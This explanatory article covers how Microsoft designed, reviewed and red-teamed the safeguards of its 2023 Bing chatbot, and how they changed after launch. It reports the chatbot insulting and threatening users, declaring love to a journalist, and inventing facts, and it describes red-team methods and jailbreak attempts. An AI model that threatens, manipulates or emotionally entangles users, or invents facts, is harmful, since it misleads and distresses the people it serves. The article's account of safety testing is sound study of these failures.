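# Microsoft's safeguards for the new Bing: how they were designed, tested and changed after the February 2023 launch

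## What was the new Bing, and what risks did it bring?

The new Bing was a version of Microsoft's search engine launched on 7 February 2023. It added written summaries beside the search results, a chatbot that took follow-up questions, and a tool that wrote emails, poems, quizzes and other text on request. OpenAI's large language model GPT-4 produced the text. Within days, some users of the chatbot, which became known as Bing Chat, were posting conversations in which it insulted them, threatened them or declared love to them. On 17 February, Microsoft limited the length of conversations. Microsoft had put safeguards in place before the launch and kept changing them afterwards. Most of what outsiders know about those safeguards comes from Microsoft, much of it from documents published after the failures.

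### The launch

In its launch post, Microsoft (2023) presented the new Bing as a way to fix a weakness of search. People made 10 billion search queries a day, and the company estimated that half went unanswered because people were using search for tasks it wasn't designed for. Searches for sports scores and weather forecasts would work as before. For a harder question, such as what could replace the eggs in a cake, Bing would combine information from several pages into one answer with links to its sources. Someone planning a trip could use the chat to refine the answer over several exchanges. Microsoft also built the chatbot into a sidebar of its Edge browser, where it could summarise a long financial report and compare the figures with a competitor's.

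Microsoft did not name the OpenAI model behind the new Bing at launch. It described the model as "next-generation", more powerful than the one behind ChatGPT and customised for search, and called its own techniques for working with it Prometheus. OpenAI announced GPT-4 five weeks later, on 14 March 2023. GeekWire reported that Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, confirmed the same day that the new Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4 all along, as many people had assumed.

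### Why Microsoft was in a hurry

Google held 93% of the world's search market, according to a StatCounter figure that Gruber (2023) quoted on launch day. Microsoft told investors that each percentage point it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year, according to *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, a March 2023 report in the newsletter Platformer. OpenAI had released its chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022 to enormous public interest. Google answered with a rival, Bard, which it announced the day before Microsoft's event but opened only to "trusted testers" (O'Brien, 2023, *Microsoft CEO says it’s important for AI to have ‘human preferences’*). In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he hoped Google would respond and wanted people to know "that we made them dance".

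The pressure inside Microsoft to release AI products began before ChatGPT came out, although *AI Search Engines Can Now Chat With Us, but Glitches Abound* (2023), an Associated Press story republished by Khaosod English, attributed the rush to ChatGPT's popularity. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times article republished by Communications Today, reported that Nadella decided in the summer of 2022 that the technology was ready and then pushed every product team to adopt it. In October 2022, Microsoft cut its ethics and society team to about seven people. The team, which helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products, had roughly 30 members in 2020. In a recording of the meeting that followed the cut, obtained by Platformer, John Montgomery, a vice president, told the team that Nadella and the chief technology officer, Kevin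 Scott, were putting "very very high" pressure on staff to get OpenAI's newest models to customers. Microsoft dissolved the rest of the team in March 2023.

One of the groups whose job was to look for problems lost most of its members in the months before the launch, though this does not prove that anyone skipped a test on Bing. The remaining ethicists joined the Bing team's daily meetings, and Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, told the Times that six years of earlier work had let the company "move nimbly and thoughtfully". Microsoft also said that its overall spending on responsible AI was rising. Commercial success was also hard to achieve. By March 2023 Bing had 100 million daily users, a third of them new since the relaunch, but in October Nadella conceded at Google's antitrust trial that even ChatGPT had not helped Bing's market share, Naishadham (2023) reported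 in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella takes the stand against Google*.

### How a language model works, and how it goes wrong

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. Given the start of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Software picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, building the answer piece by piece. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the text that went into Bing Chat's model combined the user's message, the recent conversation, the top search results, and a set of hidden instructions known as the metaprompt.

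Predicting text does not require a model to distinguish a true continuation from a false one that looks equally likely. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a well-calibrated model, roughly one whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, must invent arbitrary facts at a certain rate, however clean that text and whatever the model's internal design. Arbitrary facts are those that nobody could work out from the rest of the training text, such as the day a particular village shop opened. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to make errors about arithmetic, or about facts that recur in the training text, such as the titles of well-known books. Further training after the prediction stage may also reduce the inventions about arbitrary facts.

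Further training has not solved the problem, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the way developers grade their models. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right then earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so a developer who tunes a model for high scores is tuning it to guess. Both papers came out after the new Bing, but Microsoft knew about the symptom and warned early users, in its *Bing preview experience guide*, of responses that "sound convincing but are incomplete, inaccurate, or inappropriate".

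Search results in the input give the model a better source than its memory, but a model may not use them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites 2023 experiments in which models judged a statement partly by whether it appeared in their training text, rather than by the passage they were given.

Prejudice has a similar origin, because a model learns the slurs and stereotypes in its training text along with other patterns. In 2020, well before Bing Chat, Google stopped two of its AI ethicists, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, from publishing a paper which warned that large language models could produce abusive or discriminatory language.

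The training text also includes novels, film scripts and forum arguments, and a model that can continue all of these can write in the voice of almost any character. When a conversation starts to read like a scene, a fitting next line is one that belongs in that scene. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), which appeared three months after the launch, argues that a chatbot that seems to fear for its survival is playing a part and has no agenda of its own. It warns that a chatbot playing a threatened character could still do at least as much harm as a person under real threat, especially if it could send email or move money. Microsoft described no such abilities for Bing Chat, which searched the web and wrote text, so it could do harm mainly through what people read and believed.

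### What a chatbot adds to the risks of search

An ordinary search engine directs users to pages that other people wrote. Bing's software visits web pages, builds an index of them, and matches the user's search terms against that index. Microsoft pointed out in its guide that it "has no control over what indexed websites publish". A page in the results may be false or hateful, but the user can see who published it and compare it with other results.

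Bing Chat gave users a single answer that it wrote itself, so it could misstate a page that was correct. Microsoft later reported that answers unsupported by their sources seemed more common for calculations, company earnings, exact dates and prices. The chatbot could also write something harmful that no website had published, so removing a page from the index, a search company's usual remedy, would not help. Users could ask for such text on purpose, or try to get the model to ignore its instructions, which is known as a jailbreak.

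Bing Chat wrote as "I" and used emojis, and after the launch Microsoft's remaining ethicists recorded their worry that people would mistake it for a human or come to depend on it. A Washington Post report, reprinted in The Day as *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, described users who had concluded that the chatbot, or "Sydney" (its internal code name), was sentient.

The difference from ordinary search that mattered most for what followed is that a chatbot's replies depend on earlier exchanges. Someone who searches for the weather and then a film gets two separate lists of results. In a chat, the recent exchanges go back into the model with each new message, so a strange reply becomes part of the text the model continues from. There are also far too many possible conversations for anyone to check in advance. Microsoft acknowledged in April 2023 that users would have "millions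 of different kinds of conversations" and that finding harmful content inside one was a complex task.

According to the Times report in Communications Today, ethicists and other Microsoft employees warned in writing in about May 2022 that the technology behind the planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Some thought a search engine was an especially bad place for the chatbot, because the chatbot sometimes gave untrue details. Crampton replied that the link to search results made it more accurate. Both can be right, since a chatbot with search results may well be more accurate than one without them but still less dependable than the usual list of links.

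### Tay, the precedent

Microsoft had released a chatbot to the public before and had to withdraw it. On 23 March 2016 it put Tay, an entertainment chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter. Users sent Tay racist and misogynistic messages, Tay began to post similar ones, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. The company apologised two days after the launch in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). Before the launch, Microsoft had built filters, run user studies with varied groups and stress-tested Tay under a range of conditions. It also had an encouraging precedent in XiaoIce, a chatbot with some 40 million users in China. But Microsoft said it had made a "critical oversight" about one kind of coordinated attack.

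Microsoft drew two lessons in that apology, and they were in tension. It promised great caution and said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. It also argued that nobody can predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, often in public. Nadella returned to the second lesson at the launch of the new Bing, when he said that developers could not fit AI to human preferences and social norms in a lab: "You have to do that out in the world." Three days later, in an interview reported by Mollman (2023) in *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now*, Scott called Tay one of the events that had made the company serious about AI safety. He also accepted that Microsoft would probably still make mistakes with Bing.

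Critics soon cited Tay in faulting Microsoft. HeraldNet's column *Worse than wrong, Microsoft’s ‘Sydney’ is too convincing* said the company "should have known better". The comparison is fair about the limits of testing before release, but the two chatbots failed in different ways. Tay copied abuse from people who set out to corrupt it, whereas Bing Chat could become hostile to a user who had merely corrected it about a film's release. Defences against attackers do little to prevent that hostility.

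### Timeline

- Late summer 2022: Microsoft begins testing GPT-4, by its own later account (the date of its first access is in dispute).
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 7 February 2023: Microsoft launches the new Bing as a limited preview with a waitlist.
- 16 February 2023: Axios' *Tech gurus call AI frightening, mind-blowing* (2023) covers the columns in which Kevin Roose of The New York Times and the newsletter writer Ben Thompson describe their unsettling conversations with the chatbot.
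- 17 February 2023: Microsoft limits chats to five turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one user message and the reply to it.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI announces GPT-4, and Microsoft confirms that the new Bing runs on it.
- 16 March 2023: Fortune (2023) reports that Microsoft has opened the chatbot more widely.
- April 2023: Microsoft issues the version of *The new Bing* that describes its safeguards.
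- 4 May 2023: Microsoft (2023) announces a further round of Bing features and drops the waitlist.
- November 2023: Microsoft gives the chatbot a new name, Copilot.

Microsoft describes eight safeguards. It reviewed the system internally under its Responsible AI Standard, the company's rulebook for building AI systems. It also used red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and automated measurement of how often the chatbot caused harm. Classifiers flagged harmful messages and replies so that filters could act on them, and grounding tied answers to search results. The other safeguards were the metaprompt, the waitlist and, from 17 February 2023, the limit on turns.

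## Which internal rules and reviews applied before launch?

The Bing team had to follow the Responsible AI Standard, which applies to every Microsoft team that builds AI systems. Microsoft says it built the new Bing in line with the Standard. The company also had an extra review, called Sensitive Uses, for projects that could seriously affect people, and it ran a safety board with OpenAI that examined the most capable models before release. Microsoft does not say in its main accounts of the launch whether the chatbot went through the Sensitive Uses review.

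### The Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft wrote the first version of the Standard in 2019 and published the second in June 2022. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), a policy paper published in May, three months after the launch, describes the Standard's structure. It starts with six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Each principle has goals, which define the outcomes a team must achieve, and each goal has requirements, which are the steps the team must take. Tools and practices help teams carry out those steps. For example, one goal under accountability is that teams assess the impact of their systems, and the matching requirement is to complete an Impact Assessment.

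A team starts its Impact Assessment at the earliest stage of design. The team describes the problem the system is meant to solve and how it will do so, and lists the people it could affect, including those who are not customers. For a search chatbot, the list might include users, the publishers whose pages it summarises and anyone named in an answer. The team then sets out possible benefits and harms for each group and proposes initial measures against the harms. Microsoft has published the blank template and a guide to filling it in. The case study of the launch in *Governing AI* does not describe Bing's own assessment, so readers cannot compare the team's predictions with what happened.

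Many of the requirements follow a cycle of identifying, measuring and mitigating harm. One goal, for example, is to limit the time it takes to fix predictable or known failures. The team looks for possible harms through repeated red teaming, then measures how common each one is, because a single abusive reply in testing doesn't show how often users will see one. The team then tries countermeasures and measures again.

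The cycle works only on harms that somebody has thought to look for. In an example Microsoft gave from its own history, an academic study from outside the company found that speech-to-text technology had an error rate nearly twice as high for members of some Black and African American communities as for white users. Microsoft then brought in a sociolinguist, collected more varied speech and added what it had learned to the Standard.

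The second version of the Standard was also written before Microsoft had much experience with models like GPT-4. In *Meeting the AI moment* (2023), published five days before the launch, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, recalled that a small group of executives and specialists had begun using OpenAI technology similar to ChatGPT early in the summer of 2022, about when the second version came out. Microsoft drew up formal requirements for generative AI, which produces text or images, only in 2023, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024). The new Bing launched five weeks into that year, and the team that built it had more general rules to work with. Bing was probably one of the products from which Microsoft learned what the new requirements should be.

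### Who decides

The Office of Responsible AI, which Crampton leads, runs the system from day to day. On a training page, Microsoft lists four functions for the office: setting company-wide rules, preparing staff and customers to follow them, reviewing sensitive cases, and working on public policy. The Aether committee, an older group of researchers, engineers and policy experts dating from 2017, advises the rest of the company on the state of the technology and its risks. Product teams have their own "Responsible AI Champions", colleagues who look out for problems and suggest remedies.

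Senior executives meet in the Responsible AI Council, which Smith and Scott, the chief technology officer, chair. Members of Aether and the Office also attend, as do the business leaders who must apply the rules. The Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee of Microsoft's board oversees the whole programme.

Scott was therefore pressing staff for quick releases while co-chairing the council that was supposed to hold executives to the Standard. A council with such senior members has the authority to delay a product, which a committee of specialists might lack, but it isn't independent of the people who set the schedule. Microsoft's case study does not identify who gave the new Bing its final approval or record any council decision about it.

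### The Sensitive Uses review

Microsoft created the Sensitive Uses review because it could not write rules in advance for every way people might use AI. The review began under Aether in 2018, according to *Governing AI*, and moved to the Office of Responsible AI when that office opened in 2019.

Reporting is mandatory. In the text of the 2022 Standard, Microsoft tells teams to use prompts in the Impact Assessment to work out whether they have a sensitive use, to report it to the Office if they do, and to check again at least once a year. A system qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

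- seriously affect a person's legal status or life opportunities
- create a risk of significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine a person's human rights

The Office's Sensitive Uses team then decides how much attention the case needs and begins a review with the people building the system. It reads their Impact Assessment and product documents, questions them and consults specialists from elsewhere in Microsoft. Microsoft's training page *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes how the company handled one facial recognition case. The Champion first searched past cases for guidance on a similar situation. If there was none, the procedure was to go to an Aether working group.

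Cases that are new or could have an especially large impact go to the Sensitive Uses Panel for advice. Its members come from engineering, research, law, policy, human rights and teams that deal with customers. At the end of the review, the Sensitive Uses team lists the conditions the project must meet to go ahead, in addition to those in the Standard.

Those conditions can be substantial. After several reviews of Custom Neural Voice, a service that makes a synthetic copy of a person's voice, Microsoft restricted who could buy it, made customers apply with a stated purpose and introduced ways to confirm that the speaker had agreed. The process can also end in refusal, as when Microsoft turned down a Californian police department that wanted to run live facial recognition on officers' body and dashboard cameras. That refusal lost the company a sale, whereas holding back the new Bing would have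 meant overruling a project that the chief executive wanted quickly. Microsoft has offered no example of a comparable decision.

The reviewers handled more than 600 cases from July 2019 to May 2023, almost 150 of them from July 2022 onwards. Smith cited the second figure as evidence that the pace of reviews had increased along with the pace of AI. The increase was small, from an average of 12 or 13 cases a month in the first three years to 13 or 14 in the last 11 months. A larger increase came afterwards. In its 2024 report, Microsoft counted 300 submissions in 2023, nearly 70% of them about generative AI. If the two counts are comparable, at least half of that year's cases arrived after May, when the new Bing was already on the market.

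### Did the new Bing go through the review?

The trigger about legal status and life opportunities fits a search chatbot loosely, because the chatbot does not decide who gets a loan or a visa. It could still apply if a wrong answer caused a user to miss an immigration deadline, or if the chatbot falsely described someone as a criminal. The human rights trigger could also apply if the chatbot discriminated against a group.

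The risk of injury is the clearest reason for a review. People ask search engines about drug doses and suicidal thoughts. Smith's essay shows that Microsoft knew before the launch that the technology could produce convincing falsehoods, because its early work with OpenAI had identified this risk. A dangerous answer to a medical question was therefore a foreseeable result of ordinary use, and the definition does not require misuse.

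According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, Owen Larter of Microsoft told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the review applied whenever there was potential for psychological or physical harm. That is a lower threshold than significant injury. Microsoft could still argue that the injury has to be significant, because nearly every general-purpose product would need a special review if any conceivable accident counted. Ordinary search results, for example, can also contain dangerous medical advice.

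Microsoft also applied its Sensitive Uses review to a later version of the same chatbot, Copilot, when it added spoken conversation in October 2024. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), it did so because voice and audio brought new risks. Some of these, such as imitating a real person's voice, did not exist in Bing Chat. Still, the 2024 case shows that a consumer chatbot can qualify for this review, and putting GPT-4 into a search engine for the first time was hardly a smaller step than adding voice to an existing chatbot.

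Microsoft's main accounts of the launch do not mention a Sensitive Uses review of the new Bing. Smith did not refer to one in February 2023. In the May case study, Microsoft wrote that it had developed the product with the Office of Responsible AI, Aether, Microsoft Research and its engineering teams. The same paper explains the Sensitive Uses review just before the case study, but illustrates it with Custom Neural Voice. In October 2023, Microsoft again used Bing Chat as an example of risk management, describing testing, measurement and safeguards without mentioning the review.

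A review may still have taken place. Microsoft has named only a few of its hundreds of cases, and the office that conducts the reviews did work on Bing. But a case study of how responsibly the company had prepared would have been an obvious place to mention a completed review. The team may have decided that none of the triggers applied, or Microsoft may have carried out a review and kept it private. The company has published no findings or conditions that outsiders could compare with the chatbot's behaviour in February.

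### The joint board with OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board was a separate check on the models themselves. In a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, published eight months after the launch, Microsoft (2023) said the two companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021. They agreed on capability levels at which the board must review a model before its first release or its use in a product. Staff prepare documents for the board showing how they identified, measured and managed the risks, including the results of adversarial testing and, where appropriate, outside evaluations.

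Microsoft said the board had reviewed GPT-4, but did not give the date or outcome, or say whether the board had looked at the early version that ran in Bing. The board's record is also in dispute. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays a 2026 New Yorker investigation, which found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's clearance.

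Approval of the model would not have settled whether Bing Chat was safe, because a model can behave differently once a company adds search results, hidden instructions and filters. Only a test of the finished product covers all of these together. In the October 2023 paper, Microsoft described a second review, run without OpenAI, in which it checks the product's safeguards before release. It used the present tense and did not say whether this review existed in February.

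### The Ethics and Society team

The Ethics and Society team tried to help people apply the Standard when designing products. A former employee told Platformer that colleagues would read the principles from the Office of Responsible AI and not know how they applied. "Our job was to show them", the employee said, and to make rules where none existed. The team's engineers, designers and philosophers had also created a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which product designers imagined the harms that an AI system might cause.

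The team could warn about a product but seems to have had no power to set conditions for its release. In 2022 it examined Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E to generate pictures. It found that a prompt containing little more than an artist's name and a medium could produce images almost impossible to tell from that artist's work. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would sell an artist's work when someone searched for their name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it released the tool in several countries that October. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before release in response to the team's concerns.

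After Microsoft cut the team that same month, an employee asked Montgomery to reconsider. Montgomery refused, saying the pressures remained the same. Most of those who left the team moved to other jobs in Microsoft, and Montgomery described the change as an evolution that would put more of the work inside product teams. The remaining members said they were now too few to carry out their plans easily. On 6 March 2023, Montgomery told them on a video call that the team was closing. One employee said the closure left a gap in the overall design of AI products and had "exposed the business to risk and human beings to risk".

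A Microsoft spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that the team had played a "key role", but that the company had been moving responsible AI work into its product and design teams for years. Crampton replied more fully on 1 May in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023), writing that no single team or discipline could have met the company's objectives and that it had modelled its approach on privacy, security and accessibility, where responsibility is spread across the business. In 2022 Microsoft had put more money into its Azure OpenAI Service team, which handles the sale of access to OpenAI's models, and moved ethics specialists into user research and design. Nearly 350 employees worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time.

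The final closure came too late to affect the launch, but the October cut could have affected it, because Microsoft had started testing GPT-4 in late summer and was preparing the new Bing by October. An ethicist inside a product team is closer to the decisions and may be able to change a design earlier, but may also report to a manager with a deadline. Former members said that Microsoft's leaders had lost interest in long-term thinking as they hurried to release AI tools. Crampton's numbers are not evidence against that complaint, because they cover the whole company, including sales staff, and do not show how many people worked on Bing or whether any of them could have delayed its launch.

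### How the review works now

The Sensitive Uses review still has the same three triggers. Reviewers now also give early advice on new technology, and in 2024, 77% of the cases on which teams consulted them involved generative AI. In the Copilot Voice review, for example, testers from inside and outside Microsoft attacked both the underlying model and the finished feature, with and without safeguards. The product team then ran test conversations, some from human evaluators and some written by AI, and people checked the automated scores by reading or listening to the results. To stop the chatbot from imitating someone's voice, the team blocked any output that differed too much from the voices on offer.

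A team releasing generative AI now faces a review even if none of the triggers applies. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. Staff answer a few factual questions about what they are building, and the answers determine which requirements they must meet. Over the same 12 months, the Sensitive Uses team received more than 450 cases, bringing the total since 2019 to over 1,900. More than 30% of the new cases involved systems that act with some independence, such as AI that operates a computer. The totals do not show how many projects the reviewers refused or delayed.

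Microsoft has also rebuilt the Standard. Teams now follow core requirements that always apply, plus others for particular situations, which the company can revise without rewriting the whole document. One set of these additional requirements, the Sensitive Interactions Policy, covers open-ended conversation, memory and personalisation. It requires teams to take steps to prevent the AI from behaving as if it were human, and to set boundaries that help users avoid becoming emotionally entangled with it, with stronger protections for young people.

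## How did Microsoft's testers try to make the chatbot fail?

Microsoft's testers attacked the GPT-4 model by itself in 2022, before the company added safeguards, and later attacked Bing Chat with its safeguards switched on. Both exercises were red teaming, a term that comes from the Cold War, when red teams played the Soviet side in US Defense Department exercises, according to Ray's *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*. Computer security specialists adopted the term long before AI developers did.

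The fullest public account of the Bing tests is a case study in *What is Red Teaming?*, which the Frontier Model Forum published in October 2023. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI.

### Testing GPT-4 without safeguards

More than 20 Microsoft specialists in law, policy, AI, engineering, research, security and responsible AI tested the raw model. Their open-ended task was to find as many risks and kinds of failure as they could, and to pick out areas for closer study. In April 2023, Microsoft wrote that the testers had tried to produce harmful responses and find ways of misusing the model, to learn how it would behave without safeguards. OpenAI used the results in developing GPT-4, and Microsoft used them to plan its first safeguards for Bing.

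The team also gave a small group of national-security experts access to the model and interviewed them about the risks in their field. The case study does not report what they found.

Hanna Wallach, a research manager at Microsoft, described the other early findings in a September 2023 Microsoft Research podcast, *AI Frontiers with Hanna Wallach*. The Aether committee had rapidly evaluated an early version of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. Wallach called the evaluation a starting point, not a comprehensive assessment. The model's fluency and reasoning impressed the researchers, but the risks they knew from its predecessor, GPT-3, were still present and perhaps worse. They also found new risks. GPT-4 could stereotype or demean groups of people, invent facts and write highly persuasive language. It could also quickly pull together scientific and technical knowledge, which might help someone cause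 harm.

Wallach was especially worried about prejudice combined with persuasive writing. A stereotype in a well-made argument is harder to recognise and filter than a slur. Before the launch, Smith's essay had mentioned stereotypes and convincing falsehoods, but not persuasive language. Wallach described that only after the chatbot's failures were well known.

The testers had to work out new methods as they went along. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI Red Team in 2018, wrote in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* that the team's tools, procedures and list of failure types did not work on GPT-4. "In essence, we had to start all over again", he wrote. The AI Red Team had specialised in security, while a separate group under Forough Poursabzi studied whether generative AI could harm people or society. The two groups later joined forces.

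### Testing Bing Chat with its safeguards on

As Bing Chat neared completion, more than 50 specialists from across Microsoft tested it in weekly rounds. Each week they chose the features and risks that seemed most important, tried to make the chatbot fail, and recorded the results. They then worked with the teams that measured harms and built safeguards, so that the results influenced what those teams did next.

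The testers began with the list of risks from the raw model but found new ones, which Microsoft then investigated further. Microsoft has not said what the new risks were, so outsiders cannot tell whether any tester saw the chatbot turn hostile.

In a 2023 post about its AI Red Team, Microsoft said testers had targeted the whole search experience. Some acted as attackers, while others looked for harmful replies that an ordinary user might get without trying. A separate group of stress-testers checked the new features for shortcomings without trying to break them. This group was probably the closest Microsoft came to ordinary customers before the launch, but the company has published nothing about how many there were, what they did or how long they spent.

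Microsoft said its red team spent "hundreds of hours" on Bing Chat, in addition to its usual security checks and the earlier work on raw GPT-4. If the total was 500 hours, more than 50 people would have averaged less than ten hours each. Murgia (2023) reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI recruited 41 outside specialists for its own tests of GPT-4, and that each spent 10 to 40 hours over several months. That comes to about 400 to 1,600 hours, so the two efforts may have been of similar size.

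Testers also learn less from these hours than they would with ordinary software. A conventional program normally responds to the same input in the same way, but a language model may reply harmlessly to a message once and harmfully to the same message later. Testers have to repeat their attempts, and even then they cannot be sure that a failure will never occur.

### From a finding to a fix

Microsoft used testers' examples of prejudiced replies as "seeds" for larger sets of test questions, so that it could measure how common such replies were. Blocking only the exact questions the testers had asked would do little, because the next user would word them differently.

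To test for prejudice, Wallach's team first defined it, using categories from linguistics and the social sciences. The team then wrote questions with blanks in them, such as one that asked how to persuade a sister that dating a member of some group was wrong, with one blank for the group and another for the objection. Changing the words in the blanks could turn one sentence into many questions, each aimed at a particular harm. The team used a religious objection to test whether the chatbot would demean the group, and an objection that associated the group with terrorism to test for stereotyping. It put the questions to Bing Chat and scored the replies with a partly automated process.

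Microsoft also had to decide what the chatbot should be allowed to do. Wallach gave the example of a developer who lets a chatbot explain stereotypes in general but does not let it claim to have experienced them. Microsoft enforced its rules about harmful content mainly through the metaprompt and the classifiers. After changing either, the team could ask the same questions again to see whether harmful replies had become rarer.

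According to Crampton in Microsoft's *Seven things to know about Responsible AI*, the company had also worked out how to measure invented facts by November 2022, and its main remedy was to tie answers to search results.

Persuasive language is harder to deal with in this way. A reviewer can check a date against a source, but a persuasive paragraph may be what the user asked for. When Microsoft gave examples of its new measurements in April 2023, it listed jailbreaks, harmful content and ungrounded content, but not persuasion or the chatbot's tone.

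### When did the testing start?

Microsoft has given three different dates for its first contact with the technology, so it is unclear how much time it had before the launch.

| Date in 2022 | Where Microsoft gave it | Time until the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Early summer | Smith's essay, February 2023 | Seven or eight months |
| Late summer | *The new Bing*, April 2023, and *Governing AI*, May 2023 | About five months |
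| October | Frontier Model Forum case study, October 2023 | Three to four months |

The two summer dates can both be right. Smith did not name GPT-4 in his essay, so the group that began in early summer could have tried an earlier model, or tried GPT-4 informally before the organised testing began.

According to the case study, Microsoft became "aware of" GPT-4 in October, but Wallach and Crampton both placed its arrival in the summer. OpenAI had started recruiting its outside testers in August. Crampton's account of November also suggests an earlier start, because if Microsoft had first heard of GPT-4 in October, it would have had only a few weeks to discover that the model invented facts and work out how to measure the problem.

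Wallach's account may explain this. A couple of months after first hearing of GPT-4, Wallach learned that its latest version was going into Bing and took charge of research on the chatbot's harmful content. October could be when Microsoft assembled the larger team or began serious work on Bing. If so, Microsoft had known the model for at least five months by the launch but had worked for only three or four on the product that people would use. The summer findings may also have been partly out of date by then, since they concerned an earlier version.

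Microsoft has not said when the weekly sprints began. If they started on 1 November, there was time for 14 before the launch, counting the Christmas holidays. The company would have had about a week to measure and fix a problem found in the second-to-last sprint.

Microsoft told Digital Trends in February 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature called Sydney, which used earlier models, more than a year before. It said that what it learned had helped with the new Bing.

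### What the tests could miss

Bing Chat's testers worked for Microsoft. Employees can test a product early and know how it works, but they also know what it is for and may use it as intended. A week after the launch, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge* that people were using the chatbot for "social entertainment", a use the company had not fully envisioned.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed six exercises, including the one on Bing Chat, and found that the choice of testers affected which risks they examined. Members of the public with limited time tended to concentrate on harms that were easy to produce, so more complex risks could go untested. Specialists had more time and went into more depth but had their own priorities. Microsoft's mix of lawyers, engineers and researchers offered some protection against this. The team would have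 been better with outsiders who had no stake in the launch, and with people who might simply want to talk to the chatbot for an evening.

With a list of known risks, Microsoft could set priorities each week and keep its testers from returning to the easiest target. But the list came from tests of raw GPT-4, which lacked the instructions that gave Bing Chat its manner and role. A problem with the chatbot's personality might appear only in the finished product, and testers would have had to look beyond the list to find it. They did find some risks that were not on the list.

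The length of the test conversations is unknown. Microsoft reported after the launch that trouble appeared in chats of 15 or more questions, and that a few users had chatted for two hours. On 21 February, Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions* that such chats were "not something we would typically find with internal testing". Thurrott's *Microsoft Fiddles with Bing AI Chat Limits Again* called this disingenuous, because employees had raised concerns about the chatbot in November 2022.

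Long chats take a lot of time to test by hand. In 500 hours, testers could hold 250 two-hour conversations, with no time left to write up the results. A team with several features and risks to cover in a week would have had good reason to keep its chats short. In WGBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023), Mehdi defended the release much as Nadella had at the launch, by pointing to the limits of lab testing. This argument is persuasive about the variety of things people will say to a chatbot, but it is less convincing about why testers missed problems in long chats, because an employee can talk to a chatbot for two hours.

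Outsiders could judge these possibilities better if they had the test results. Developers had published specific examples of harmful output for three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, but Microsoft had not done so for Bing Chat. There were no standard rules on what a company should disclose. Feffer and colleagues also warned that treating red teaming as an answer to every risk came close to "security theater".

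### What Microsoft's testers learned later

In July 2023, Microsoft (2023) promised to have independent outside experts test any new, highly capable models that it trained itself. Bing Chat ran on OpenAI's model, so this promise would not have covered it. The AI Red Team described the commitment more broadly in its own post, as independent red teaming of all "high-risk AI systems" before release.

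By July 2024 the combined red team included a neuroscientist and a linguist, and its members together spoke 17 languages. Ray described it as separate from the people who build the products, though it was still part of Microsoft. It carried out 67 operations in 2024, according to DIGIT.

In January 2025 the team published *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which drew on more than 80 operations since 2021. The paper recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair, because a fix can create a new risk. The weekly Bing sprints had already followed much the same pattern. By 2025 the team also had software that could repeat an attack many times and estimate how often it would succeed. This addressed one weakness of the manual tests in 2022, when each extra attempt took up a tester's time.

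Other lessons are closer to what went wrong with Bing. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguished users who attack a system from users who trigger harmful output by accident. They thought the accidental case was probably worse, even when the output is identical, and complained that most safety research assumes an attacker. They also warned that standard tests measure only harms that people have already defined. For example, a chatbot could do well on a test for hate speech and violence but still declare its love to a married journalist.

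The testers found that software could score a reply for hate speech or explicit content, but only a person could say whether it made them uncomfortable. In recent operations, testers had played users in distress, such as someone who had lost a relative or was thinking of self-harm, and had kept the conversation going over many turns. These tests were much closer to how people had talked to Bing Chat than a single hostile question would be. Almost two years after the launch, the team was still writing its guidelines for such tests, with help from experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. Siva Kumar acknowledged that the industry still handled psychological and social harms less well than security failures, which it had dealt with for longer.

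## How did Microsoft estimate how often the chatbot would cause harm?

Microsoft ran Bing Chat through thousands of simulated conversations in which a language model played the user. GPT-4 then labelled the transcripts, following guidelines that Microsoft had originally written for human experts. Microsoft used the labels to calculate a defect rate, the share of tested conversations in which the chatbot produced a given kind of harm.

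### Why Microsoft needed to count failures

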